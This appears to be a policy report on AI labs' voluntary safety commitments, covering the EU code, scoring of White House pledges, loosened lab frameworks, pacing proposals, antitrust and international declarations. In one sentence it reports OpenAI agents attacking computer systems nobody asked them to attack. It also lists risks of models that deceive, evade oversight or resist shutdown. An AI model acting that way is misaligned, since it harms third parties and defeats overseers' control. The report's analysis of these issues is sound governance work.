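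The number of signatories is a poor guide to the code's breadth. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* counted 26 in August 2025, five more than the Commission listed a year later, but all seven well-known companies it named were still there. Most of the 21 probably have no model advanced enough for the safety chapter to matter. The Commission lets such companies sign that chapter anyway, which demands very little of them. Meta's absence matters far more than the departure of a few small firms.

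In July 2026, Meta did sign a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the other signatories, but not xAI. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026), Meta's head of European public policy, presents the signature as a continuation of labelling work the company announced in February 2024.

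Meta accepted the code that matched its existing practice and refused the one that did not, which looks like a selection effect. But an earlier promise may have helped create that practice and so made the later code easy to accept. In July 2023, seven months before it announced its labelling work, Meta promised the White House that it would develop watermarks or similar ways to mark AI-generated content. The spread of fake images and approaching European legislation may also have prompted the labelling work, and Meta did not distinguish between these reasons in its post.

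### Sixteen companies and thirty checks

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the first comprehensive check of the 2023 commitments. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. For example, the commitment on red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) becomes three indicators: whether a company runs such tests itself, whether it brings in outsiders, and whether the tests cover every listed risk, from biological weapons to bias. A company earns a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 show it did what the indicator describes.

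OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83 percent. Apple met four, or 13 percent. The average was about 52 percent.

| Commitment | Average score | A closer look |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such content, and all of those got full marks |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 described capabilities; five published safety evaluations |
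| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Share information on risks | 53% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they shared it with government |
| Red-team models | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every listed risk |
| Address society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helped citizens understand AI |
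| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The figures for model weights come from the abstract of Wang and colleagues' study and include a score of zero for Palantir. In the detailed results, Palantir gets full marks, which would raise the average to 23 percent and leave ten companies at zero.

The scoring explains part of the gap between the top and bottom rows. Companies that made no audio or images got full credit for marking them, while companies with hardly any models of their own scored zero on protecting weights. A fairer comparison includes only the companies to which each promise clearly applied. The eight that made audio or images averaged about 84 percent on marking them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 44 percent on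 protecting weights. One of the six, Meta, scored zero, but it published the weights of its main models at the time and so had less to protect.

Companies that signed earlier did better. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, and the eight that followed in September averaged 44.6 percent. Apple did not sign until July 2024, so it had only about five months to show results, while the other two groups each had more than 15. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises better fit what the first group already did, which would be a selection effect in who signs first.

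The first group's lead may reflect the kind of company more than the date of signing. Six of its seven members belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, and they averaged 74.4 percent. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7 percent, below the average of the later group. Large labs have the resources to write long reports on their models, and they attract more questions from journalists and regulators. The forum also publishes technical reports intended partly to help companies keep their voluntary commitments, so membership may have helped.

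The two groups also signed slightly different texts. The July version covered new models more powerful than any then on the market, while the September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. A July signatory that had fallen behind could therefore argue that the promises about new models did not apply to its next release. Wang and colleagues scored every company on its most important model, so a low score does not always mean the company broke a promise.

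Because the text was uniform, it also included commitments that made little sense for some companies' businesses. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring promises to each company or its role in the supply chain. A 2024 White House pledge on sexual abuse images did this by giving Meta and Microsoft different duties. Gilligan's argument for unequal treaty obligations also supports this approach.

### Why silence is weak evidence

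A company scored zero on any indicator it said nothing about. But only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, included a promise to publish information, so companies could have kept the other seven without telling anyone.

The companies may also have had good reasons not to disclose more. If two labs protect their weights in the same way but only one publishes a description of its access controls, only that lab earns points, even though publishing might make its weights easier to steal. A lab may also lack permission to disclose what it has shared with a government or another company. However, every indicator on protecting weights was met by at least one company, which suggests that the others could have published a little more without putting their models at risk.

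How strongly a company's silence suggests a broken promise depends on the promise. A reward for reporting flaws works only if people know about it, so a company that offers one has good reason to advertise it. Half of the companies show no sign of such a reward, and most of those probably did not offer one. A company's silence about how it watches for disloyal employees is much weaker evidence that it does not watch for them.

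Published statements can also make a company look better than it is. Wang and colleagues gave Meta a point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. They credited constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour conflicted with them. They were stricter about some of the companies' own claims. For example, Salesforce cited its reward programme for security flaws but got no credit because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

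Loose wording made the scoring harder. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and disagreed on 117, about a quarter. The whole team then settled on final scores. If two people who had studied the same documents often disagreed on whether a company had kept its promise, the company could easily find a reading that suited it.

Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review got similar results when she asked the seven original signatories directly about their progress a year after they signed. Six answered. Wang and colleagues report that she found evidence of progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but less on sharing information, public reporting and outside reports of flaws. Both checks are limited by what companies were willing to say about themselves.

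### Cheap promises, useful promises and the exceptions

Companies seem more willing to keep promises that require little of them or are good for business. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which is also a form of advertising. Only five published safety evaluations, which could put customers off, although the same commitment covered both. All 16 had also joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, and that was enough to meet the indicator on taking part in a forum for sharing information. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that let the institute examine their models directly.

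Several results do not fit this pattern. Rewards for reporting flaws cost little compared with training a model and make a company's product better, yet half of the companies scored zero. Helping citizens understand AI must be among the cheapest promises of all, and no company met that indicator. The agreements between the two labs and the institute are an exception in the other direction, because they risked unwelcome findings and the companies could have declined them, as the other 14 apparently did. (The agreements may also have reassured customers, so they were not pure sacrifice.)

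xAI's choice of chapters is harder to classify. If safety were always the most burdensome obligation, xAI should have declined the safety chapter first. Instead it objected most strongly to the copyright rules, which concern the material companies may use to train their models. The promises a company finds expensive depend on its business, and safety promises are not always among them.

Under the free-riding account, we expected companies to guard their weights with or without a pledge but neglect to share information. The scores do not refute this prediction, even though companies averaged 17 percent for weights and 53 percent for sharing. Nearly half of the sharing score comes from the indicator for a consortium that every company had joined, and without it the average falls to 37.5 percent. A company can also score low on weights while guarding them well, if it does not say so.

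Cost and commercial value therefore explain part of the record. They explain less well why the six forum members outscored everyone else, since thorough testing is probably more work for labs with more capable models. Public attention is plausibly another reason, and it would also help explain why some lesser-known Seoul signatories never published a framework and why companies did so little about promises that nobody was checking.

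### What would settle it

Scores from a single date can't separate selection from real change. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report six months after making a pledge, partly to clarify whether the pledge changed their behavior. Researchers could also apply the same 30 indicators to what each company had published before July 2023, and then to each following year. They would need web archives, because companies often remove old documents from their websites.

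If the pledge only attracted companies that were already careful, the first seven signatories should have been ahead by June 2023 and improved no faster afterwards. If it changed behaviour, Apple should have improved mainly after signing in July 2024. Companies that never signed, such as Mistral and xAI, would show how much practices were changing anyway. The evidence would still be weak, because so few companies signed late or stayed out, and those that did differ from the leading labs in many other ways.

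Internal records would be better evidence for promises that companies keep in private. An outside auditor could check when a lab first approved a budget for protecting its model weights, hired the security staff and limited access. The auditor could then publish only those dates and an overall grade. If the budget came before the White House proposed the commitments, the pledge cannot have caused it. Auditors working under the 2026 accord could collect these dates from the start, provided they also record what each company was doing before it signed.

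The EU code allows a comparison within a single company, much like the branches of Convention 102. xAI signed the safety chapter but not the ones on transparency and copyright, though the law covers all three subjects. Researchers could track safety measures and copyright policy, starting before July 2025, at both xAI and a company that signed every chapter, such as Google or OpenAI. If xAI fell behind that company on copyright but kept up on safety, signing probably made a difference beyond what the law required, unless xAI was already planning to do more on safety when it chose its chapter.

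## Do AI companies' promises weaken or strengthen in response to rivals?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all rewritten the safety frameworks they first published in 2023 and 2024. All three companies have extended their frameworks to new dangers but have also made some precautions depend on what other labs do.

### Three frameworks and their revisions

| Date | Company | Added | Loosened | Main reason given for the change |
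|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | First framework, with a promise to pause if safeguards were not ready | – | – |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | First framework; no release if risk stayed above "medium" after safeguards | – | – |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | First framework, with thresholds for four kinds of dangerous capability | – | – |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Clearer thresholds, each tied to required safeguards | Routine tests every six months instead of three; an exception for reckless rivals | A year's experience with rules it found too rigid |
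| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | A recommended security level for each threshold; risks from deceptive models | Adoption may depend on other labs | Protection works only if every lab has it |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | AI self-improvement as a separate risk | Persuasion no longer tracked; an exception for careless rivals | Usage rules suit persuasion better; a rival's release can change the overall risk |
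| May 2025 | Anthropic | – | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | A change in the standard's scope |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Harmful manipulation; models that might resist shutdown | Some thresholds redefined around the most critical threats | New research and experience with the framework |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Regular risk reports and a public safety roadmap | The general promise to pause | Rivals would carry on regardless |

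The labs did not always weaken their commitments when a rival did. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, a closely related danger, to the risks it tracks.

Some loosening also had no obvious connection to rivals. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. A company that may miss its own deadline has a reason to change the rule even if no competitor has acted, although competition gives it more to lose by waiting.

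Anthropic has broadened its exceptions for rivals. In 2023 it allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and said it would consult governments first. By October 2024 the exception applied if any developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Escape clauses can spread between labs, as safety practices can. Google DeepMind and OpenAI published their own exceptions within the next six months.

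### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework classes a model as "High" capability if, for example, it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI promises strong safeguards before it releases such a model. But if another developer releases one without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger.

It must first confirm that the rival has done this. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

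The argument for the clause is clearest in the case of misuse. Suppose a free model already gives detailed help with dangerous biology. If OpenAI refuses all such questions, it turns away legitimate researchers, while anyone planning an attack uses the free model. The strict safeguard then hinders legitimate research almost as much as before but prevents much less harm.

This argument is weaker for other risks. If a lab might lose control of its own model, a rival's carelessness does not make that model safer. The rival's model may even make caution more valuable, because society has two dangerous systems to contain. Yet OpenAI's clause covers all the risks the company tracks, including AI that improves itself.

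Even for misuse, several small increases in risk can add up. Suppose the first poorly safeguarded model raises the yearly chance of a serious attack from 1 to 10 percent. Four other labs then relax their safeguards, and each adds 1.5 percentage points. Each could argue that it barely changed the risk, but together they raise it from 10 to 16 percent.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Under its earlier frameworks, Anthropic had to stop training or hold back a model if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. The 2026 version replaced this with a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic also promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

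Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense to keep unilateral commitments while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also argued that governments had done less than it had hoped and that no company alone could achieve some of the strongest protections, such as securing its models against the best-resourced states. On this view, a careful lab that stops alone loses its influence and lets less careful labs take the lead.

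Anthropic's new promise to delay is weakest when the race is closest, because it binds only the leader. If two labs are level, neither has to wait, even if each would gladly do so if the other did. A promise to delay if the other lab also delayed would work better here, but Anthropic did not make one in that form.

Anthropic's promise to match competitors could raise or lower standards. If Anthropic matches the most careful lab, any improvement elsewhere raises its obligations. If it matches the average, all the labs could weaken their safeguards together without Anthropic breaking its promise.

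### Reciprocity or an excuse

A clause that lets a company weaken its promise in response to rivals can be honest reciprocity. In the six-party model, the prospect of others cutting their effort discourages parties from leaving. But that model assumes that parties see what the others do and reduce their effort by a fixed amount. Four features would help outsiders tell a reciprocal clause from an excuse.

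| | Google DeepMind, February 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named trigger | Other labs not adopting similar protocols | A rival's high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Anthropic not leading, or risk not significant |
| Outside confirmation | None specified | None required, though OpenAI must share supporting information | Leaders judge; outsiders review some risk reports |
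| Public notice | None specified | Yes | Regular risk reports |
| Limit on how far safeguards may drop | None specified | Must stay above the rival's | Must match or surpass competitors' efforts |

OpenAI's clause is the most specific, but its lower limit could let the least careful lab set the level for everyone. Suppose two labs block 99 percent of dangerous requests and a third blocks 20 percent. If the first two only had to stay ahead of the third, both could drop to 21 percent. A fixed minimum of, say, 90 percent would prevent this while still letting labs loosen their safeguards somewhat. OpenAI's condition about overall risk adds some protection, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met it.

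Outside confirmation matters because a lab has an interest in finding its rival careless. An independent tester could try the same dangerous requests on both companies' models and publish the results before either company changed its safeguards. Giving the rival advance notice would also help, since it might fix the problem, especially to avoid being publicly named as the reason another lab weakened its commitments.

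### Lab leaders call for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for labs to improve their models more slowly. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that this was necessary because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps, each with different conditions. Within nine hours, the leaders of three rival labs had endorsed the general idea, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

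| Leader | What he supported | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Giving outside evaluators access similar to employees' | None; Anthropic committed alone |
| | Common limits on the pace of progress | Agreement among labs in democracies, with government support for some steps |
| | Limits that include authoritarian countries | Agreement between governments, with a way to verify it |
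| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Pacing, and the same access for evaluators | Followed Anthropic's offer, but did not want to wait for new laws |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Said Amodei was right | Promised nothing specific in that post |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct | Details still needed working through |

Amodei also argued that democracies could slow down only by as much time as they led China, because a longer delay would let Chinese projects pull ahead. The labs' promises to one another therefore depended partly on the progress of companies that had made no commitments.

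David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, their statements would look like a bid for regulation that suited them. The dare was a reasonable test, because a company can easily support a joint slowdown if it can always blame someone else when the slowdown doesn't happen.

The promise on evaluators partly passed that test. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House accord had recommended similar steps for other labs.

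### A delay of six weeks, or of two to three days

Anthropic took a more expensive step on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, for its next model. It moved the start from November to January, at least six weeks later, to allow time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend.

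Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay did not require rivals to do anything in return. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay substantial because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic might wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to safety projects.

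The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that the effect is small because research continues during the delay. For example, a better training method discovered in December would come too late for a run started in November, but a run started in January could use it. Anthropic would therefore recover much of the time lost by starting six weeks late.

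Lifland expected another of Anthropic's promises to slow progress more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop later ones. This would have a larger effect than a single late training run because it would interrupt progress every time a better model could speed up work on the next. He estimated that if the rule lasted throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five.

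These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks it slightly understates the effect of the pretraining delay. They also measure only how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect its weights from theft, the delay could be well worth it even if the next model is just as capable by spring as it would have been otherwise. Lifland's group wants a much longer slowdown, so it has reason to judge the delay by how long it postpones those capabilities.

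Outsiders also cannot tell how far the delay went beyond Anthropic's baseline, because they cannot see whether the company would have been ready to start in November or would have needed better security anyway. Its finances may have made waiting easier too, since it had just raised $81 billion in its stock market debut (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The transfer of staff is stronger evidence of a real sacrifice, provided they do not return in January.

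### Shared limits and how to measure them

Hours after Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for the limits to change over time and for labs to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each one. The company said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

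Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future* as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This criticism is fair until labs agree on numbers, after which it would be too harsh. If a lab can move a limit whenever its confidence grows, the limit doesn't restrain it unless people outside the lab can judge whether that confidence is justified.

OpenAI had already suggested perplexity as a measure. Perplexity is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so lower is better. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's perplexity record. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that the figures would help competitors but thought shared safety measures were more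 urgent. Under his proposal, labs would promise not to cross a common limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

On 4 December, 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and said the company was "responding in kind". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had publicly remarked that OpenAI was sharing more than Anthropic (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). This is a small but clear case of a lab reciprocating after its main rival disclosed useful information.

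But Kaplan doubted that loss would work as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. A limit on loss would encourage labs to rely more on that stage, which has alignment problems of its own. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 respectively on an index of capabilities. A limit that stopped GPT-4o from getting any better at prediction would still have allowed o3.

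In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among open-weight models, capability at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier. If the same were true of the leading labs, the cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, because labs would put more work into improvements the cap didn't limit.

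Labs could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. Labs could also keep discovering better training methods while the cap was in force, then use them all at once when it ended or one lab broke it. Larsen and colleagues still favoured the proposal, provided a reasonable third party enforced it, because labs could improve a flawed standard once they had one.

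Each lab has reasons to prefer one measure over another. A lab that relies heavily on reinforcement learning would lose less from a cap on pretraining, and a lab that is behind would lose nothing until it caught up. Kaplan's objections are sound regardless of Anthropic's interests, but labs can delay a commitment indefinitely by debating how to measure it.

### What competition law allows

Shared limits create a legal problem that unilateral ones mostly avoid. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, but weigh the benefits and harms of most others. A joint pause is a difficult case because it could be the most useful safety measure available but also looks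 like an agreement to restrict output.

Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow waiver so that labs could discuss safety. On 18 September, six days after the leaders' statements, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

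The subscribers must point to facts that suggest an agreement, because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel conduct alone is not enough. Companies may also jointly ask the government for laws that restrict them. Anthropic's own delay and a call for legislation are therefore both fairly safe legally.

Conditional promises are legally riskier. A public offer to slow down if rivals do the same could look like an invitation to collude, and the Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies that publicly invited competitors to raise prices, even when no agreement followed. The reciprocity that could sustain a deep safety promise is therefore also what makes it most resemble a cartel. Felstead finds a similar problem in OpenAI's charter, which promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it. OpenAI could legally stop competing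 on its own, but helping the rival would presumably require that lab's consent.

Labs that agree to delay models may not be able to defend the agreement under antitrust law by citing safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, though the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. A court might treat the labs' agreement the same way unless they could show that it improved competition or that a law authorised it.

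Existing law still lets labs develop tests together, report accidents to one another and adopt technical standards, depending on the details of each arrangement. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. Altman said OpenAI did not need an exemption before working on safety, which is plainly true of evaluators and of any limit it adopts alone. Existing law may also allow Pachocki's proposal, since Kaplan describes it as something labs could adopt individually.

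To protect a joint pause, Felstead suggests amending a law that covers research ventures but not agreements to restrict output. The new protection would apply only to time-limited restrictions with a demonstrated link to a safety risk. In the meantime, labs could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. Guidance would make it harder for a lab to use antitrust law as an excuse for inaction.

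### Imitation upward and erosion downward

Amodei believes that a careful company can improve its rivals' practices through recruitment as well as public pressure. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is an executive's account of his own strategy's success. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that candidates might also praise a practice to win a job at Anthropic.

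Mowshowitz's more serious objection is that the strategy works best for the leading company, according to Amodei, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. A rival may copy Anthropic's evaluators and also train its next model sooner to keep up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, similarly distrusts the arrangement because the company offering to set the pace was in the lead.

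Publishing frameworks, admitting evaluators and sharing data have spread most readily between labs. These steps impose some burden, but a lab can take them without falling far behind. Promises to hold back a model have weakened over the same years, most clearly at Anthropic. The training delay runs against that trend, but it is one decision by one company, and OpenAI responded the same day by proposing shared limits. So far, there is much stronger evidence that labs push one another toward lasting commitments on transparency than on restraint.

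### What would settle it

Researchers could list every change that loosened one of the three frameworks and check what happened in the three months before it. If labs usually weaken a safeguard after a rival releases a dangerous model with less protection, competition is probably weakening their promises. If they usually do so when their own next model is about to trigger the safeguard, as in May 2025, the problem has more to do with cost and poor planning. To guard against coincidence, researchers would need to compare these periods with similar ones in which no safeguard changed.

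The training delay offers a quicker test. Embedded evaluators could record when each lab planned to start its next large training run, when it started, and why any date changed. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind postpones a run and its internal records show that it did so to follow Anthropic's example, a rival has copied a promise that slows its own work. If both bring their runs forward, the delay may have mainly helped the labs that did not join it.

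## What governments have promised each other about AI

Governments have promised one another less about AI than the leading labs promised at Seoul. No summit text commits them to hold back dangerous models built by companies based in their countries. Since 2023, governments have endorsed declarations at four AI summits, endorsed several texts on military AI, and negotiated one treaty, which is not yet in force.

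### Four summits, from 28 countries to 90

| Summit | Endorsed by | United States | China | Main promise about dangerous models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | "Resolve" to cooperate on frontier risks |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU; ministers: 27 and the EU | Yes | No | "Plan" to share test data and identify thresholds for severe risk |
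| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | No | Yes | Very little |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes | "Recognize the importance of security" |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), agreed at Bletchley Park in England, warns that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The governments resolved to identify shared risks, support research and develop safety policies, but accepted that national approaches might differ. The declaration contains almost no commitment that a government could clearly fail to meet.

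Six months later in Seoul, ministers were more specific and set themselves a task and a deadline, which the Bletchley text had not done. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) reproduces their statement, which describes severe risks from models that help terrorists and other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and from models that evade human oversight. Ministers recognised their role in promoting outside evaluations of models developed in their own countries. They also planned to work with companies on thresholds for severe risk, with the "ambition" of having proposals ready before the Paris summit.

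The Paris statement set no such thresholds. Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft from 30 January 2025 that barely mentioned AI risks, and it quoted experts who called the draft a "wasted opportunity". Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Expert Comment*, welcomed the move away from the earlier summits' narrow focus on safety, but they too thought Paris had missed a chance to improve global governance.

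The New Delhi declaration is the broadest and the shallowest of the four. The full text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), contains the word "voluntary" ten times but never "risk" or "safety". Governments "take note" of a charter on access to AI, a platform for sharing successful uses and several similar initiatives. The paragraph on security mentions "industry-led voluntary measures". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration. A government that endorsed it could close its AI testing institute without contradicting the text.

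Countries kept joining after the summit. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and organisations at the close. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 within days, according to Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026), and the ministry's list now has 92 names. It includes both Russia and Ukraine, and all 28 original Bletchley countries except Nigeria and Türkiye.

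For frontier safety, whether the United States and China have both signed matters more than the total number of signatories, since most of the leading labs are based in those two countries. Both endorsed the first and latest texts, but each missed one in between.

### Two refusals at Paris

Britain did not sign the declaration at the Paris summit. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the government agreed with much of the declaration but found too little "practical clarity" on global governance and too little on national security. Britain did accept some commitments at the summit, signing separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

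The Law Gazette noted that the United States gave no formal reason. But Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". He also argued that countries buying cheap technology from authoritarian states would be chaining themselves to a master, according to the German broadcaster DW.

Britain said it wanted a text that did more about security, and the United States said it feared too much regulation. Some observers doubted the British explanation. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the declaration. Downing Street denied that it was following the Americans, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025).

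Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi text a year later adds to the doubt, because that text has no more practical detail on global governance and barely addresses national security. The government may have changed its mind, or decided that refusing had achieved little. The American endorsement is easier to explain, since the text favours innovation, industry-led measures and respect for national sovereignty.

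Refusing to sign is also a poor way to free ride. A non-binding declaration requires almost nothing of a government, so it could sign, do nothing, and still benefit from other countries' efforts. Both the signatures and the two refusals at Paris are therefore weak evidence of whether governments are cooperating.

### A treaty that lets governments choose how to cover companies

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Under its text (Council of Europe, 2024), governments must apply the treaty's principles, such as transparency, oversight and accountability, to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, a government may either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies.

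The second option gives governments a great deal of discretion. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) confirms that they need not pass new laws and may rely on voluntary measures. Many of the treaty's articles require governments to "adopt or maintain" measures, and the report explains that keeping existing rules can meet this requirement. A country that already meets the treaty's standards can therefore join without changing anything, so its membership would have no depth.

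National security is largely outside the treaty. The treaty applies when the police use facial recognition to find a burglar, but a government need not apply it when an intelligence agency uses the same software to find a spy. The government must still respect human rights law in that case. National defence is excluded altogether.

The treaty's third exemption covers research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption may matter more for frontier AI, because some of the worst dangers, such as the theft of a model's weights, can arise before a lab releases anything. Governments must still exchange information about risks that emerge in research, but only "as appropriate".

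The Dutch government's Treaty Database lists 21 signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* and only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026.

| Signatory | Status | How it will cover private companies |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Ratified May 2026 | Apply the principles, through the EU's AI Act |
| Norway | Signed September 2024 | Apply the principles |
| Ukraine | Signed May 2025 | Take other appropriate measures |
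| 18 others, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan | Signed | No declaration listed |

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the five. If four more signatories, including three members, ratified on 10 January 2027, the treaty would enter into force on 1 May. China took no part in the negotiations, so it can join only by invitation. The Council can issue an invitation only after the treaty is in force, and only if every party agrees.

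Critics think the treaty makes too many concessions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) argues that the vague duty on private companies makes the law less predictable, which is especially risky because companies develop and deploy so much AI. It also objects to the "blanket exemption" for national security.

Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the way the treaty covers public authorities and companies makes sense only in the context of its negotiation. Eleven countries from outside the Council took part, including the United States, Japan and Israel, and they had very different traditions of regulating business. A single strict rule for companies might have driven some of them away.

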